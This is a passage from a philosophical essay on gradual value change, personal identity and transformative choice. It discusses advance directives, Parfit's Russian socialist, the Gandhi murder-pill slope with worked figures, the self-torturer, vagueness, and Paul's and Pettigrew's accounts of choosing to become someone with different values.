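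Even if people do speak literally, a survey can show only how they judge identity, and they may be wrong. The effect of direction is a reason to doubt their judgement. If observers see a loss of identity mainly in changes they dislike, they are partly judging whether the change is good, and people with different values could reach the opposite conclusion about the same change. Relatives of a patient with dementia can also tell that something has gone because their own values stay much the same while the patient's change. If a whole society's values shifted together, nobody in it could make that comparison.

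### Margo's earlier wishes

Someone has to decide which values should govern the patient's care, whether or not the patient is still the same person. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considers Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student used to visit. Margo enjoyed mystery novels, though she opened them at a different place each day, and she kept painting the same simple picture. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He then asks whether her doctors should treat her if she now catches pneumonia.

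Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in things people enjoy, such as Margo's painting. Critical interests concern what people think makes their life as a whole good, such as raising children well or not ending their days in helpless dependence. Dworkin thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own sense of what is important. Margo can no longer form such a sense, so on his account she can't overrule her earlier one, and the document still expresses her autonomous choice. He allows that there may be other reasons to treat her, since letting a happy woman die may seem unforgivable, but he thinks the doctors could not claim to be respecting her autonomy by doing so.

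Agnieszka Jaworska replies, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), that Dworkin asks too much of patients, because a person can value something without seeing how it fits into a whole life. People who value something, rather than merely wanting it, think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and their sense of their own worth may depend on living up to it. Jaworska describes a patient, Dr B, who could no longer remember much but cared about contributing to a research project and had little interest in the games at his day centre. She thinks such patients still have critical interests and that carers should help them act on their present values. Her reply applies to Margo only if Margo values her painting and reading in this sense and doesn't merely enjoy them.

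For Dworkin, a slower decline could strengthen or weaken the document, depending on what Margo did with the time. If a stroke had suddenly destroyed her competence, the document would have been her last competent decision. If she had several years between the diagnosis and the loss of competence, she could have learned what the illness was like and changed her mind. A document she kept unchanged through those years would have more authority than one she had signed in good health and forgotten. A long decline also makes her last competent decision harder to identify, because competence fades gradually. If Margo crossed out her instructions late in the illness, her doctors might be unable to tell whether she still had the authority to do so.

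For Jaworska, a slow decline mainly lengthens the period in which she and Dworkin disagree. A patient may spend years unable to see life as a whole but still able to value things, and throughout that time Dworkin would give authority to the patient's earlier values and Jaworska to the current ones. Someone who reached the same condition overnight would have the same claim to have their current values respected, because that claim depends on what the patient can still do.

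One could also argue that the document has no authority because too little psychological connectedness links Margo to the woman who signed it. That argument depends on how much she has changed in total, not on how fast. *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* describes an awkward consequence of this view. If such documents lapse once people are "no longer themselves", they never apply, because people write them for exactly that situation. Tobia adds that someone who thinks the document has lapsed may be reacting to the decline rather than to the amount of change.

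### The Russian who binds his later self

Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* describes a case in which nobody loses competence. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man making the request as only a later self. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

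Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. People make exceptions when something clouds the recipient's judgement, as when a smoker who asked a friend to withhold cigarettes begs for one. The Russian's judgement is clear, so his wife can't use that exception. Parfit thinks she might still feel bound, because she made the promise to the young man she loved and married, and he is no longer there to release her.

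A faster change could give the wife more reason to doubt her husband's judgement. If he had woken from a fever with new opinions about property, for example, she would have good reason to wait. After twenty years of gradual change, she can't assume that he is ill. He may have learned something about the estates that the young man would have accepted as a reason to keep them, or he may just have become used to being rich. He has a much better claim to be released if he learned something, but she can't tell which happened from the length of time alone.

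The story also favours the young man. In the version Parfit published in 1984, he calls the older man his "corrupted later self". Tobia's experiment reversed the politics, so that the young man wanted to keep the land from the peasants and the older man wanted to give it to them. Participants were then more willing to say that he was the same person and that he was free to release his wife. So the young socialist's authority over his later self may seem strong partly because readers share his ideals. Someone who supports binding the future to present values should ask whether they would still support it if those values were worse.

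Parfit's discussion also shows that it can matter how fast one person changes compared with another. If the person who received a promise changes faster than the person who made it, the one who made it may feel committed to the earlier self and think that the later self can't waive the commitment. The Russian's wife is in this position only because she has kept more of her old outlook than he has. If her ideals had faded as fast as his, she would probably have signed the papers without feeling that she was betraying anyone. Her promise might have weakened too, since Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. The Russian's precaution therefore protects his ideals only if his wife keeps hers for longer than he does.

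## Pills that change values one per cent at a time

Parfit's Russian socialist loses his ideals over decades, and nobody can say exactly when. In Scott Alexander's blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, every step is visible. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. Someone then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and could save lives by giving the money to charity. After each pill, he gets the same offer again.

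Suppose the original Gandhi, after careful thought, would stop at five pills. The Gandhi who decides whether to take a sixth has only 95 per cent of the original pacifism, so he cares a little less about non-violence and thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5 per cent less pacifist than himself, he eventually ends up killing people.

### The moving baseline

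Some invented numbers illustrate how this happens. Let Gandhi's regret be the amount he would pay to undo the change, and suppose that $n$ pills cause the original Gandhi $0.1n^2$ million dollars' worth of regret. His net gain in millions is then

$$n - 0.1n^2$$

The fifth pill adds 0.9 million of regret, but the sixth adds 1.1 million, which is more than the payment of 1 million dollars per pill. So he wants to stop at five, with 5 million dollars, 2.5 million of regret and a net gain of 2.5 million.

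If each new Gandhi measures regret from his own starting point, the sixth pill looks like a first pill to the Gandhi who has taken five. It adds only 0.1 million dollars of regret, so he takes it, then takes the seventh for the same reason. He goes on to 100 pills and collects 100 million dollars. By the original Gandhi's standard, the regret amounts to 1,000 million dollars, a net loss of 900 million.

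If we divide the pills into twenty rounds of five, Gandhi expects at the start of each round to gain 2.5 million from it, judging by the values he holds at that point. These expected gains add up to 50 million. The pills and payments are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference between a gain of 50 million and a loss of 900 million comes from the moving baseline.

The case shows that approving each step in a series is not the same as endorsing the whole series on reflection. At each stage, Gandhi approves of the next pill, but the original Gandhi, who knows what the pills do, would reject them all.

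Most people would probably keep some attachment to their old standard. If Gandhi's baseline moves by half a point with each pill, he stops after nine pills and is 0.9 million ahead by his original values. If it moves by nine-tenths of a point, he stops after 45 and is 157.5 million behind by those same values. Some remaining attachment to the old values can therefore stop the change, but perhaps much too late.

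None of these sums mentions time. Gandhi could take the pills in one afternoon or over a century, and the result would be the same as long as each pill moved his baseline. The size of the pills does matter. Suppose that they come in different sizes, always at a million dollars per percentage point, and that the baseline moves completely after each one:

| Size of each pill | Payment | Regret by the standard held just before | Gandhi's choice | Pacifism lost in the end |
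|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 million | 0.1 million | accepts every time | 100 points |
| 5 points | 5 million | 2.5 million | accepts every time | 100 points |
| 20 points | 20 million | 40 million | refuses | none |
| 100 points | 100 million | 1,000 million | refuses | none |

He accepts any pill smaller than ten points and refuses any larger one. Small steps remove the protection that his original values would have given. They give him more chances to stop, which is why small steps usually seem safer, but his values have already changed by the time he gets the next chance.

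### Two relatives: the heap and the self-torturer

The slide resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. If we repeat this step often enough, we conclude that a million grains don't make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the step is tempting because "heap" is vague and seems to tolerate small differences. Parfit's spectra, in which no single switch seems to decide whether a patient survives, are also sorites arguments.

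People who follow the heap argument to the end can see that it has gone wrong, because they still know what a heap is. After a hundred pills, Gandhi sees nothing wrong, because the pills have changed the values he judges by. His slide also doesn't depend on vagueness, since in the example above he knows before taking any pills that five is exactly the right number.

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a closer parallel in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, but he can never turn it down. In one retelling, he receives 10,000 dollars for each turn. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each turn seems to earn him money without adding pain. But the high settings are agonising, and he would eventually give back everything he had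 earned to return to zero. Quinn wrote that "most of us are like him in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013). He compared the case to eating, smoking and idleness, where one more bite, puff or lazy hour makes no noticeable difference.

| | Heap | Self-torturer | Gandhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why one step seems harmless | the word is vague | he can't feel the difference | he judges it by already altered values |
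| Standard of judgement | fixed | fixed | moves with each step |
| View from the end | the argument has gone wrong | he would pay to go back | he is content |

The self-torturer's values don't change. He dislikes pain as much at setting 1,000 as he did at zero, which is why he regrets what he has done. In the blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), he can compare all the settings once a week. Regular reviews of the whole change therefore don't remove the temptation, but they let him judge accurately whether he has gone too far. Gandhi could hold the same reviews, but he would judge the change more leniently each time.

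The increments of pain may be detectable to some degree. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy's proposal to let the self-torturer try the settings many times in different orders and describe how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent, which would give him evidence that each turn makes the pain slightly worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, whatever he would say on other occasions. A similar record could reveal changes in values that are too small to notice at the time. It wouldn't help Gandhi, because he already knows how far his values have moved and no longer minds.

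### Where could a line go?

Someone who wants to limit a gradual change has to decide where to stop, and it is hard to defend stopping at one point instead of the next. The main theories of vagueness explain this difficulty in different ways.

The epistemic theory holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. Some particular grain completes the heap, and some particular pill is the first to reduce Gandhi's pacifism too far. On this view, Gandhi has to choose where to stop without knowing where the boundary is. If going too far is much worse than stopping early, he should leave a margin of safety. Many people find the theory hard to believe because it implies that the way people use the word "heap" somehow fixes an exact number of grains.

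Other philosophers think that the boundary is indeterminate. According to supervaluationism, the best-known theory of this kind, a vague word can be made precise in several legitimate ways, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them. So it is true that some pill is the last acceptable one, but it is not true of any particular pill that it is the last. Gandhi can't discover the right line, but he can still make a mistake by stopping where no legitimate reading allows.

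Degree theories drop the sharp division between true and false, so "Gandhi is a pacifist" becomes slightly less true with each pill. If each pill lowers its truth by 0.01, then on a standard version the claim "if he was a pacifist before this pill, he still is" is 0.99 true. Someone who treats a hundred such claims as completely true ignores a hundred small losses. This suggests adding up the losses instead of looking for the pill that ends his pacifism. But the numbers need justification, and values may not fit on a single scale. If a man became more willing to kill in self-defence and less willing to support a war, it would be hard to say whether he had become more or less of a pacifist.

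*Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* argues that the self-torturer also faces a heap paradox, at least if each turn hurts very slightly. In Elson's precise version, each turn brings money worth five units of benefit and increases the total pain by about a third. The tenth turn adds 4.4 units of pain and the eleventh adds 5.8, so the self-torturer should stop at ten. If his preferences are vague, he can't identify the best setting, but still not every turn is worth taking. Elson concludes that the self-torturer should simply pick a setting in the borderline zone, because every setting outside it is definitely worse than some setting inside it.

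Exactly where the line falls matters little for Gandhi too. By the original Gandhi's values, he gains $2.5 million from five pills, $2.4 million from four or six, and $2.1 million from three or seven. An arbitrary line near the best one costs him at most a few hundred thousand dollars, while having no line costs him $900 million. Theories of vagueness can help the original Gandhi choose a line, but they can't make a later Gandhi respect it.

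### Oaths, hostages and long-term projects

Alexander therefore suggests that Gandhi commit himself before the first pill. He could swear an oath to take only five. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. This turns five pills into a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that becomes special because people treat it as the dividing line. If Gandhi foresees that each pill would lead to the next and can't bind himself, he should refuse even the first, so the commitment is worth 2.5 million dollars to him.

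By his own standard, the 95-per-cent Gandhi would gain 2.5 million from five more pills. The threat of losing his possessions will stop him only if he still values them at more than that. The oath works only if the pills leave his respect for oaths intact. He would also like to use the original Gandhi's method himself, drawing a new line at 90 per cent.

He may still keep to his original limit if he thinks he wouldn't keep to any other. Taking all 95 remaining pills would earn him 95 million dollars but, by his present standard, cause 902.5 million dollars' worth of regret. Alexander compares this to playing a computer game late at night. Ten more minutes always seem better than going to bed, so a player who decides ten minutes at a time will keep playing. The player may be frightened enough to stop if the choice seems to be between stopping at midnight and playing all night.

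The philosopher Michael Bratman similarly advises the self-torturer to plan to stop at a certain setting and stick to the plan, because if he abandons it he has little reason to think he would keep to any other. Tenenbaum and Raffman are unconvinced. They see nothing irrational in planning to stop at setting 25 and stopping at 26 instead, since he gets more money and no noticeable extra pain. They argue that a rational person can still expect to stop before the final setting, because it is plainly unacceptable. That is a good reply in the self-torturer's case, because he will hate pain just as much at 26. Gandhi has less reason for confidence, because each pill also weakens his reason for stopping at the next.

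Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer needs no exact plan. They compare him to someone writing a book, who could skip any single hour of work and still finish, and who might often prefer to read one more newspaper article. But a writer who always followed that preference would never finish. People with a long project whose conditions for success are vague must therefore do enough over the whole period, and they may work on it even when something else looks better at the moment. The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. He acts rationally if he stops at any point that achieves both acceptably. If he goes too far, the whole pattern of choices is irrational, even if no single turn was irrational.

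This account fits the early stages of gradual value change quite well. Someone whose project is to live a non-violent life can refuse the next pill without proving that this particular pill would ruin the project. But the account relies on the person still having that project. A Gandhi who has lost half his pacifism may be committed only to a mostly non-violent life, and may stop taking the pills at a point that suits this weaker commitment.

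*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post, also criticizes the account, arguing that most such aims are graded instead of vague. Authors want a better book more than a worse one, rather than aiming at some vague level of adequacy. If Gandhi's pacifism is like that, every pill is a loss to him, and he needs a stable standard for weighing the losses. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the planning approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's approach incomplete.

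A line may also control what people do without preserving what they care about. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, another blog post, recommends firm rules for protecting values against long-term drift, such as always going to a weekly meeting with people who share them. A commenter objects that such rules protect the behaviour a person's present values favour, but the values may still change, leaving the person bound to a life they no longer want. Others reply that people strengthen their values by acting on them, which seems true of many habits. Gandhi's line protects both his behaviour and his values, because by refusing the sixth pill he keeps the values he has left.

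Lines that societies draw can move as well. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, imagine a law under which courts may not execute murderers with an IQ of 70 or below. The number prevents arguments about who counts as intellectually disabled, but people can then ask why 71 is treated so differently from 70. They may move the limit one point at a time, just as they might have stretched the original concept. Constitutional limits and supermajority requirements make this harder, as long as enough people still support them.

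### Does this condemn all growth?

A rule against any change that people's younger selves might have rejected would rule out most people's moral education. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, points out that a series of small changes can also lead to something better. Many people who grew up with racism and sexism recognised them as wrong only after accepting small changes, and defenders of slavery and segregation used slippery-slope arguments against those changes.

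Reflective endorsement is a less restrictive test, because the earlier person judges the change with full information. A man who loses a prejudice after working with the people he despised has learned something about them that could have persuaded his earlier self. The million dollars offered to Gandhi gives him a reason to take the pill, but no reason to think murder is less bad.

This reply doesn't cover the committed racist whom no information would persuade. Suppose someone pays a murderer a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1 per cent more peaceful. With the same numbers as before, he would end up 900 million dollars worse off by his original standard, but nearly everyone else would welcome the change. The moving baseline explains how people come to accept a change they would once have rejected, but not whether their original values deserved protection.

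Rizzo and Whitman discuss a related worry they call the presentism objection. If people will welcome a future decision when they make it, opposing it today seems to favour today's values for no good reason. Rizzo and Whitman answer that people can have values about which values they and their successors should hold. That justifies Gandhi in resisting the pills, but it would equally allow the murderer to resist his, so people also need to defend the standards they use to compare future values.

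### What makes a slope slippery

LaFollette also complains that slippery-slope arguments often lack evidence that the first step will lead to the last. A counsellor who tells a recovering alcoholic not to have even one drink can point to what happened the last few times the person drank. Nobody has similar evidence that parents who go out to dinner will end up spending their children's college money on a cruise. LaFollette thinks people with good evidence should simply present it, and that without evidence the argument only appeals to fear.

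The Gandhi example stipulates the causal link between one step and the next, but in real cases someone has to find it. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes several possible links, using the example of a law requiring gun owners to register their weapons. Registration might move the baseline by leading people to see gun ownership as a privilege the government grants, which would make confiscation seem more acceptable. Or people might be too busy to resist any one small restriction, as the self-torturer ignores each small increase in current. Registration might also make confiscation easier, even if nobody's values changed, because the police would know which houses to search. Volokh finds the practical mechanisms more plausible than a change of attitude in this example.

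Rizzo and Whitman add a mechanism that works like the heap paradox. Suppose judges rate cases from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for some action, and treat cases less than 0.1 apart as alike. They act in a case at 0.95, then in similar cases at 0.9 and 0.85, and by following precedent they eventually act in a case at 0.1. They may share one theory of the law throughout. But they wrongly assume that if one case is like a second, and the second is like a third, the first must be like the third.

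People who accept one small change after another may have changed their values, or they may be tired, busy or bound by precedent. One way to find out which is to let them return to the starting point without penalty. The self-torturer would accept at once, while Gandhi, after a hundred pills, would refuse. A refusal suggests that people's standards have changed, but it isn't conclusive, because they may have learned something along the way.

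Pace can also affect how far the standard moves. Each pill changes Gandhi's baseline immediately, whereas people usually take time to get used to a new law or custom. If a government proposed confiscation a week after introducing registration, most voters would judge it by the views they held before either law. After thirty years, many voters would never have known life without registration. A slower schedule can therefore make the later steps easier to accept, even if the steps are no smaller.

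## Choosing to become someone with different values

Gandhi knows what each pill will do to him, but people who decide to have a child, emigrate or enter a monastery can't find out beforehand what the new life is like or how they will feel about it. The decision may also change the values by which they later judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies decisions with both features, known as transformative choices.

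### The vampire's offer

In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that you have a one-time chance to become a vampire. Modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and they are immortal, fast and strong. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires. They say it is fabulous, but when you ask for details, they say that no human can understand.

Part of the difficulty is not knowing what the new experience will be like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Paul's example of the durian, a fruit that some people say smells like dead rats. You can't learn from this description what a durian tastes like or whether you will enjoy it. But becoming a vampire, unlike tasting a durian, changes what you care about as well as what you know.

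Critics think Paul exaggerates how little people can imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's view that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives someone at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind suggests that a person with a good imagination can scale up from babysitting. Paul replies that if someone's earlier experience was similar enough, having a child would no longer be transformative for that person. So whether a choice is transformative depends on the chooser's history. Someone who has already made most of a change may find the last step easy to imagine, although for some changes, such as becoming a vampire, no one has had any partial experience.

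Your friends' enthusiasm for being vampires is poor evidence of how you would judge that life now, because they judge it by vampire values. If the bite made people delight in a life they would once have found wretched, they would recommend it just as warmly. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa compare such cases to a mystery box. Everybody who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, and it seems rational to look. But people who look into the box presumably keep their old values, so their enjoyment is some evidence of how you would judge the experience now.

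The converts may also differ from you in ways that matter. Sarah Moss gives the example of a survey in which half the people who have given birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. Someone who isn't sure whether they will have an epidural can't assume they have a one in two chance of finding birth miraculous. If you were deciding whether to become a vampire, you wouldn't know which differences to ask about.

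### Why the usual calculation fails

Ordinary decision theory tells people to multiply the value, or utility, of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i u_i$$

A bet with an even chance of winning 105 dollars or losing 100 has an expected value of 2.50 dollars, so it is better than not betting. Someone considering the vampire's offer can't do the same calculation, because the utility of being a vampire depends largely on what being one is like, which they don't yet know. Even if they knew, they would have to choose between the utility they assign to it as a human and the utility they would assign to it as a vampire. A more cautious rule, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, also requires them to rank the outcomes.

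The calculation doesn't always need exact figures. McKinnon points out that many trans people suffer severe depression before they transition and are at risk of suicide. They may not know what life after transition will be like, but they know enough about the alternative to choose rationally. An ordinary human with a reasonably good life can't decide whether to become a vampire this way.

A third obstacle may be that the person who chooses to change is not the one who benefits. Pascal's Wager is the argument that it is worth trying to believe in God because a believer may win infinite happiness. Chan objects that if faith would turn the unbeliever into a different person in the sense that matters for self-interest, the unbeliever gains nothing from that person's happiness. A gradual conversion might overcome this objection if an unbroken chain of psychological connections is enough to make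 the happiness the unbeliever's own. But it would not help the unbeliever imagine having faith, or decide whose values to use in making the choice.

Paul's own solution is for people to ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become, rather than whether they will enjoy it. Someone who does want to discover this can rationally accept the offer. But curiosity seems a poor reason to have a child, who will have to live with the result. It also doesn't help someone choose between two new lives, since both would satisfy it.

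### Opting, converting and drifting

Paul's vampire candidate knows that the decision is momentous, but in real life people often change just as much without noticing that they have made such a decision. In her mid-1980s essay *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways a person's life can be transformed.

Someone who accepts Paul's offer is opting, which means making a choice that they know is irreversible and will change their core beliefs and desires. Ullmann-Margalit's examples of opting include King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. People who opt keep thinking about the life they didn't choose, and they may judge the success of their actual life against it.

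Converts also know that their lives are about to change, but they typically feel they have no choice, and afterwards they regard their old life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that the apostles who left their families to follow Jesus were converts in this sense.

Drifters know that they are making decisions but don't realise that any of them is big. They see only in retrospect that a series of small steps determined how they would live. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people becoming committed to a career or a marriage without definitely deciding on it. Janis and Mann mention a study that found the same pattern among law-breakers, who at no single stage chose a life of crime. Ullmann-Margalit thinks drifters may be deceiving themselves if any informed observer could see where their first steps were leading.

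Drifting in this sense differs from value drift. A couple may drift into a happy marriage for reasons that both of them would have accepted at the start. People can also change for good reasons without making any relevant decision. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that mundane experiences can add up to a transformation. They describe a white person living in a neighbourhood where most people are not white. Officials dismiss the neighbours' complaints, public services are patchy and the police are rough with teenagers. The resident first sees each incident as a mishap, but over time comes to recognise the racism and care about it. The resident never chose to change, but their earlier self could have accepted the evidence that changed them.

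### Aspiration: working towards a value

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) describes people who change their values slowly and on purpose, which she calls aspiration. Someone who wants to appreciate classical music but mostly finds it dull can't yet see what is good about it. They keep listening anyway and ask people who love it what they are missing. Callard says aspirants act on proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons that only the person they are trying to become will fully understand.

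Callard developed this account partly to solve a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If my new value follows from values I already have, I have only worked out what I was committed to all along. If it doesn't, it seems to be something that happened to me, not something I did. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. Aspirants look up to the person they hope to be, rather than designing that person according to their present values, and they judge their efforts by how close they have come to understanding what that person cares about.

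According to *Aspiration*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of Callard's book, other philosophers who write about transformation usually assume that it starts with one simple decision to be changed. Callard thinks this is wrong even for becoming a parent. Couples who say "let's go for it" have often spent years learning about children and imagining life with them, so they are already partway through the change when they say it.

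Suppose two sisters care little about religion at thirty and are both devout at forty. The first marries a believer, goes to services to keep him company, makes friends there, and one day notices that she couldn't live without religion. The second feels that there is something in the services she doesn't yet understand. She reads, prays without knowing whether she is doing it properly, and asks people whose faith she admires where she is going wrong. The sisters are equally devout at every age in between, so their values have changed at the same pace. But only the second has been directing the change. She also reflects on it far more often, so less changes between one reflection and the next, and she can give up if the faith turns out to be hollow.

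Aspiration needs time, because people can't learn to value something without practice, but time isn't enough by itself, as the first sister shows. The effort also doesn't show that the new value is a good one. A recruit can work as hard at becoming a loyal cult member as a student works at becoming a doctor, and if the later self sets the standard, the recruit may take every remaining doubt as a sign that they haven't understood yet.

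Aspiration is also a problem for the test of reflective endorsement. If people can fully grasp a value only by coming to hold it, nobody can give the original person the full information that the test requires. The best available substitute is a weaker test of whether the original person, knowing what an outsider can know, would think the attempt worthwhile.

### Giving future selves a vote

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, spent a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His solution, summarised in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), is to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them and must take their values into account. In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a role that passes from one member to the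 next. The head may give some extra weight to their own projects but also has obligations to the other members.

Suppose that someone values their present life at 10. They value the changed life at only 2, but if they change, their later self will value it at 12. Let $w$ be the weight of the present self and $1-w$ the weight of the later self. The changed life is then worth

$$2w + 12(1-w) = 12 - 10w$$

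If the person stays as they are, their later self will have the same values as their present self, so staying is worth 10 whatever the weights. Changing is better only if $12 - 10w$ is greater than 10, which means $w$ must be below 0.2. With equal weights, changing is worth 7, so the person should stay as they are.

The calculation can also allow for uncertainty about how the later self will feel. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the later self will value the new life at only 2, the new life's expected value to that self falls from 12 to 11. The present self's weight must then be below about 0.11. Pettigrew thinks that people can estimate such chances from what happened to others who made the same choice. He argues that future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them, and that past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices, but his rules don't fix how much.

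One worry is that the method favors creating someone who is easily pleased. If the bite produced a vampire who valued the new life at 100, the method would require you to accept the bite even if you found the vampire's pleasures repellent, unless your present self had a weight of about 0.92 or more.

A more basic objection is that the 2 and the 12 may not be on the same scale. A utility function records which options a person prefers and the relative strength of those preferences. Doubling all the later self's numbers therefore leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, but it makes the changed life worth 24 to the later self, and changing then wins whenever the present self's weight is below about 0.64. Halving the original numbers makes the changed life worth 6, and changing never wins. The threshold of 0.2 means nothing without a reason to think that one unit of utility matters as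 much to one self as to the other.

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare the welfare of different people. Pettigrew proposes a way of scaling the selves' utilities to each other, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, it is an open question whether any such method works. Gradual change helps somewhat, because neighbouring selves have more in common and so are easier to compare. One could match each self's scale to the next self's along the chain, but the errors may compound. If each of twenty comparisons overstates the later self's utilities by 5 per cent, the last self's figures will be about 2.65 times too high, more than enough to reverse the answer in the example.

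Paul also objects that Pettigrew's method treats my future self as a third party whose interests I must balance against mine, whereas I would normally expect to live that life myself. This objection seems weaker when the change is large, because many people do regard a future self with alien values as something like a stranger. Giving that stranger a say is better than ignoring them.

### Can smaller steps make the choice rational?

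A slower transformation doesn't by itself make Paul's choice any easier. If the vampire's bite took ten years to work and nobody could stop it, you would still have to decide today without knowing what you were choosing. Splitting the decision into steps might help, because you could consider your situation after each one and decide again.

Ullmann-Margalit recommends breaking a big decision into small, reversible steps where possible. Someone unsure about marrying can live with the other person first. An academic with an offer from a country they have never visited can teach there for a term, then bring the family for a year, before deciding whether to move. After the trial year, the academic may no longer see the final decision as a big one.

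Small steps also make other people's advice more useful. A human learns little from a vampire's praise of being a vampire, but someone one step ahead of you still shares most of your values and can describe the next step in terms you understand.

Russell Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, applies similar reasoning to human enhancement. Moderate enhancement raises abilities to levels within or near the present human range, while radical enhancement raises them far beyond it, for example by enabling a person to run as fast as a cheetah. Blackford doesn't think a change in values is in itself a reason to refuse enhancement. People regularly choose to become parents, soldiers or doctors, knowing that their priorities will change, because their present values include some openness to new ones. But they can watch other parents and doctors first. Blackford calls radical enhancement doubly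 unknown because it would transform people and nobody has undergone it yet. In Callard's terms, it would be more like an adventure than an aspiration.

Blackford therefore argues that the path to radical enhancement must go through moderate enhancement, with "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations". The first people to take each step could become role models for later ones. Blackford also gives a social reason to care about pace. If some people changed so suddenly that they and everyone else stopped feeling spontaneous empathy for each other, cooperation could break down. A slower introduction might give the rest of society time to adapt or catch up, though not if the gap kept widening.

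### What happens to the original decision

People may be able to imagine each step from the one before and still be unable to imagine the destination from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a relationship that begins with a smile and continues with coffee and then dinner. None of these steps transforms anybody, but decades later, the couple realise that they could never have imagined what they now have. Splitting the choice into steps let them decide sensibly about coffee and dinner, but they never had a chance to decide about the relationship as a whole.

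Hardly anyone minds arriving at a good marriage step by step, but the same process can hide a decision that a person would have wanted to make. Someone who deliberately splits a big choice into steps knows at the start that it is big. If they later attend only to the next step, they become a drifter in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. The academic who has rented out their house, found schools for the children and made new friends can still go home, but each of these steps makes returning harder. They may also be less keen to return than they expected, partly because they have learned about the country and partly because they have become someone who likes it there.

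Pettigrew's weights show how splitting can alter the answer even if nobody learns anything new. Suppose that the change from the earlier example goes in five equal steps, and that each new self values its own life 0.4 more than the previous self valued theirs. Suppose also that small departures from one's present values cost disproportionately little, as they did for Gandhi. If the cost grows with the square of the distance, a change that costs the first self 8 when it comes all at once costs the self who takes each step only 0.32. Every self gives equal weight to itself and to the next one:

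| Offer | Staying | Change, to the self who decides | Change, to the self who results | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change at once | 10 | 2 | 12 | 7 | refuses |
| First of five steps | 10 | 9.68 | 10.4 | 10.04 | accepts |
| Last of five steps | 11.6 | 11.28 | 12 | 11.64 | accepts |

The three steps in between work out the same way. The person refuses the leap but accepts all five steps, and ends up with the life they originally valued at 2. If the loss they felt were proportional to the distance, they would refuse the first step as well, so the result depends on how people feel about small losses.

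Pettigrew's method can limit step-by-step change by giving weight to the values of past selves. If each later self gave the original self just 5 per cent of the weight and divided the rest equally between itself and the next self, the person would take the first step and refuse the second. But Pettigrew argues for giving past selves weight only where they made sacrifices, and doing so would hinder good changes as well as bad ones. Blackford notes that earlier generations might have prevented the loss of many sexual taboos if they had foreseen it. His stocktakes are meant to limit how bad the worst outcome could be by present standards, while leaving later people free to welcome changes that would have dismayed their ancestors.

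## Radical enhancement through many moderate steps

People might reach radical enhancement through a series of moderate enhancements, with a chance to stop after each one. Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but thinks people should avoid the radical kind, whether it comes quickly or slowly. He expects radically enhanced people to stop caring about their earlier lives.

### What radical enhancement might take away

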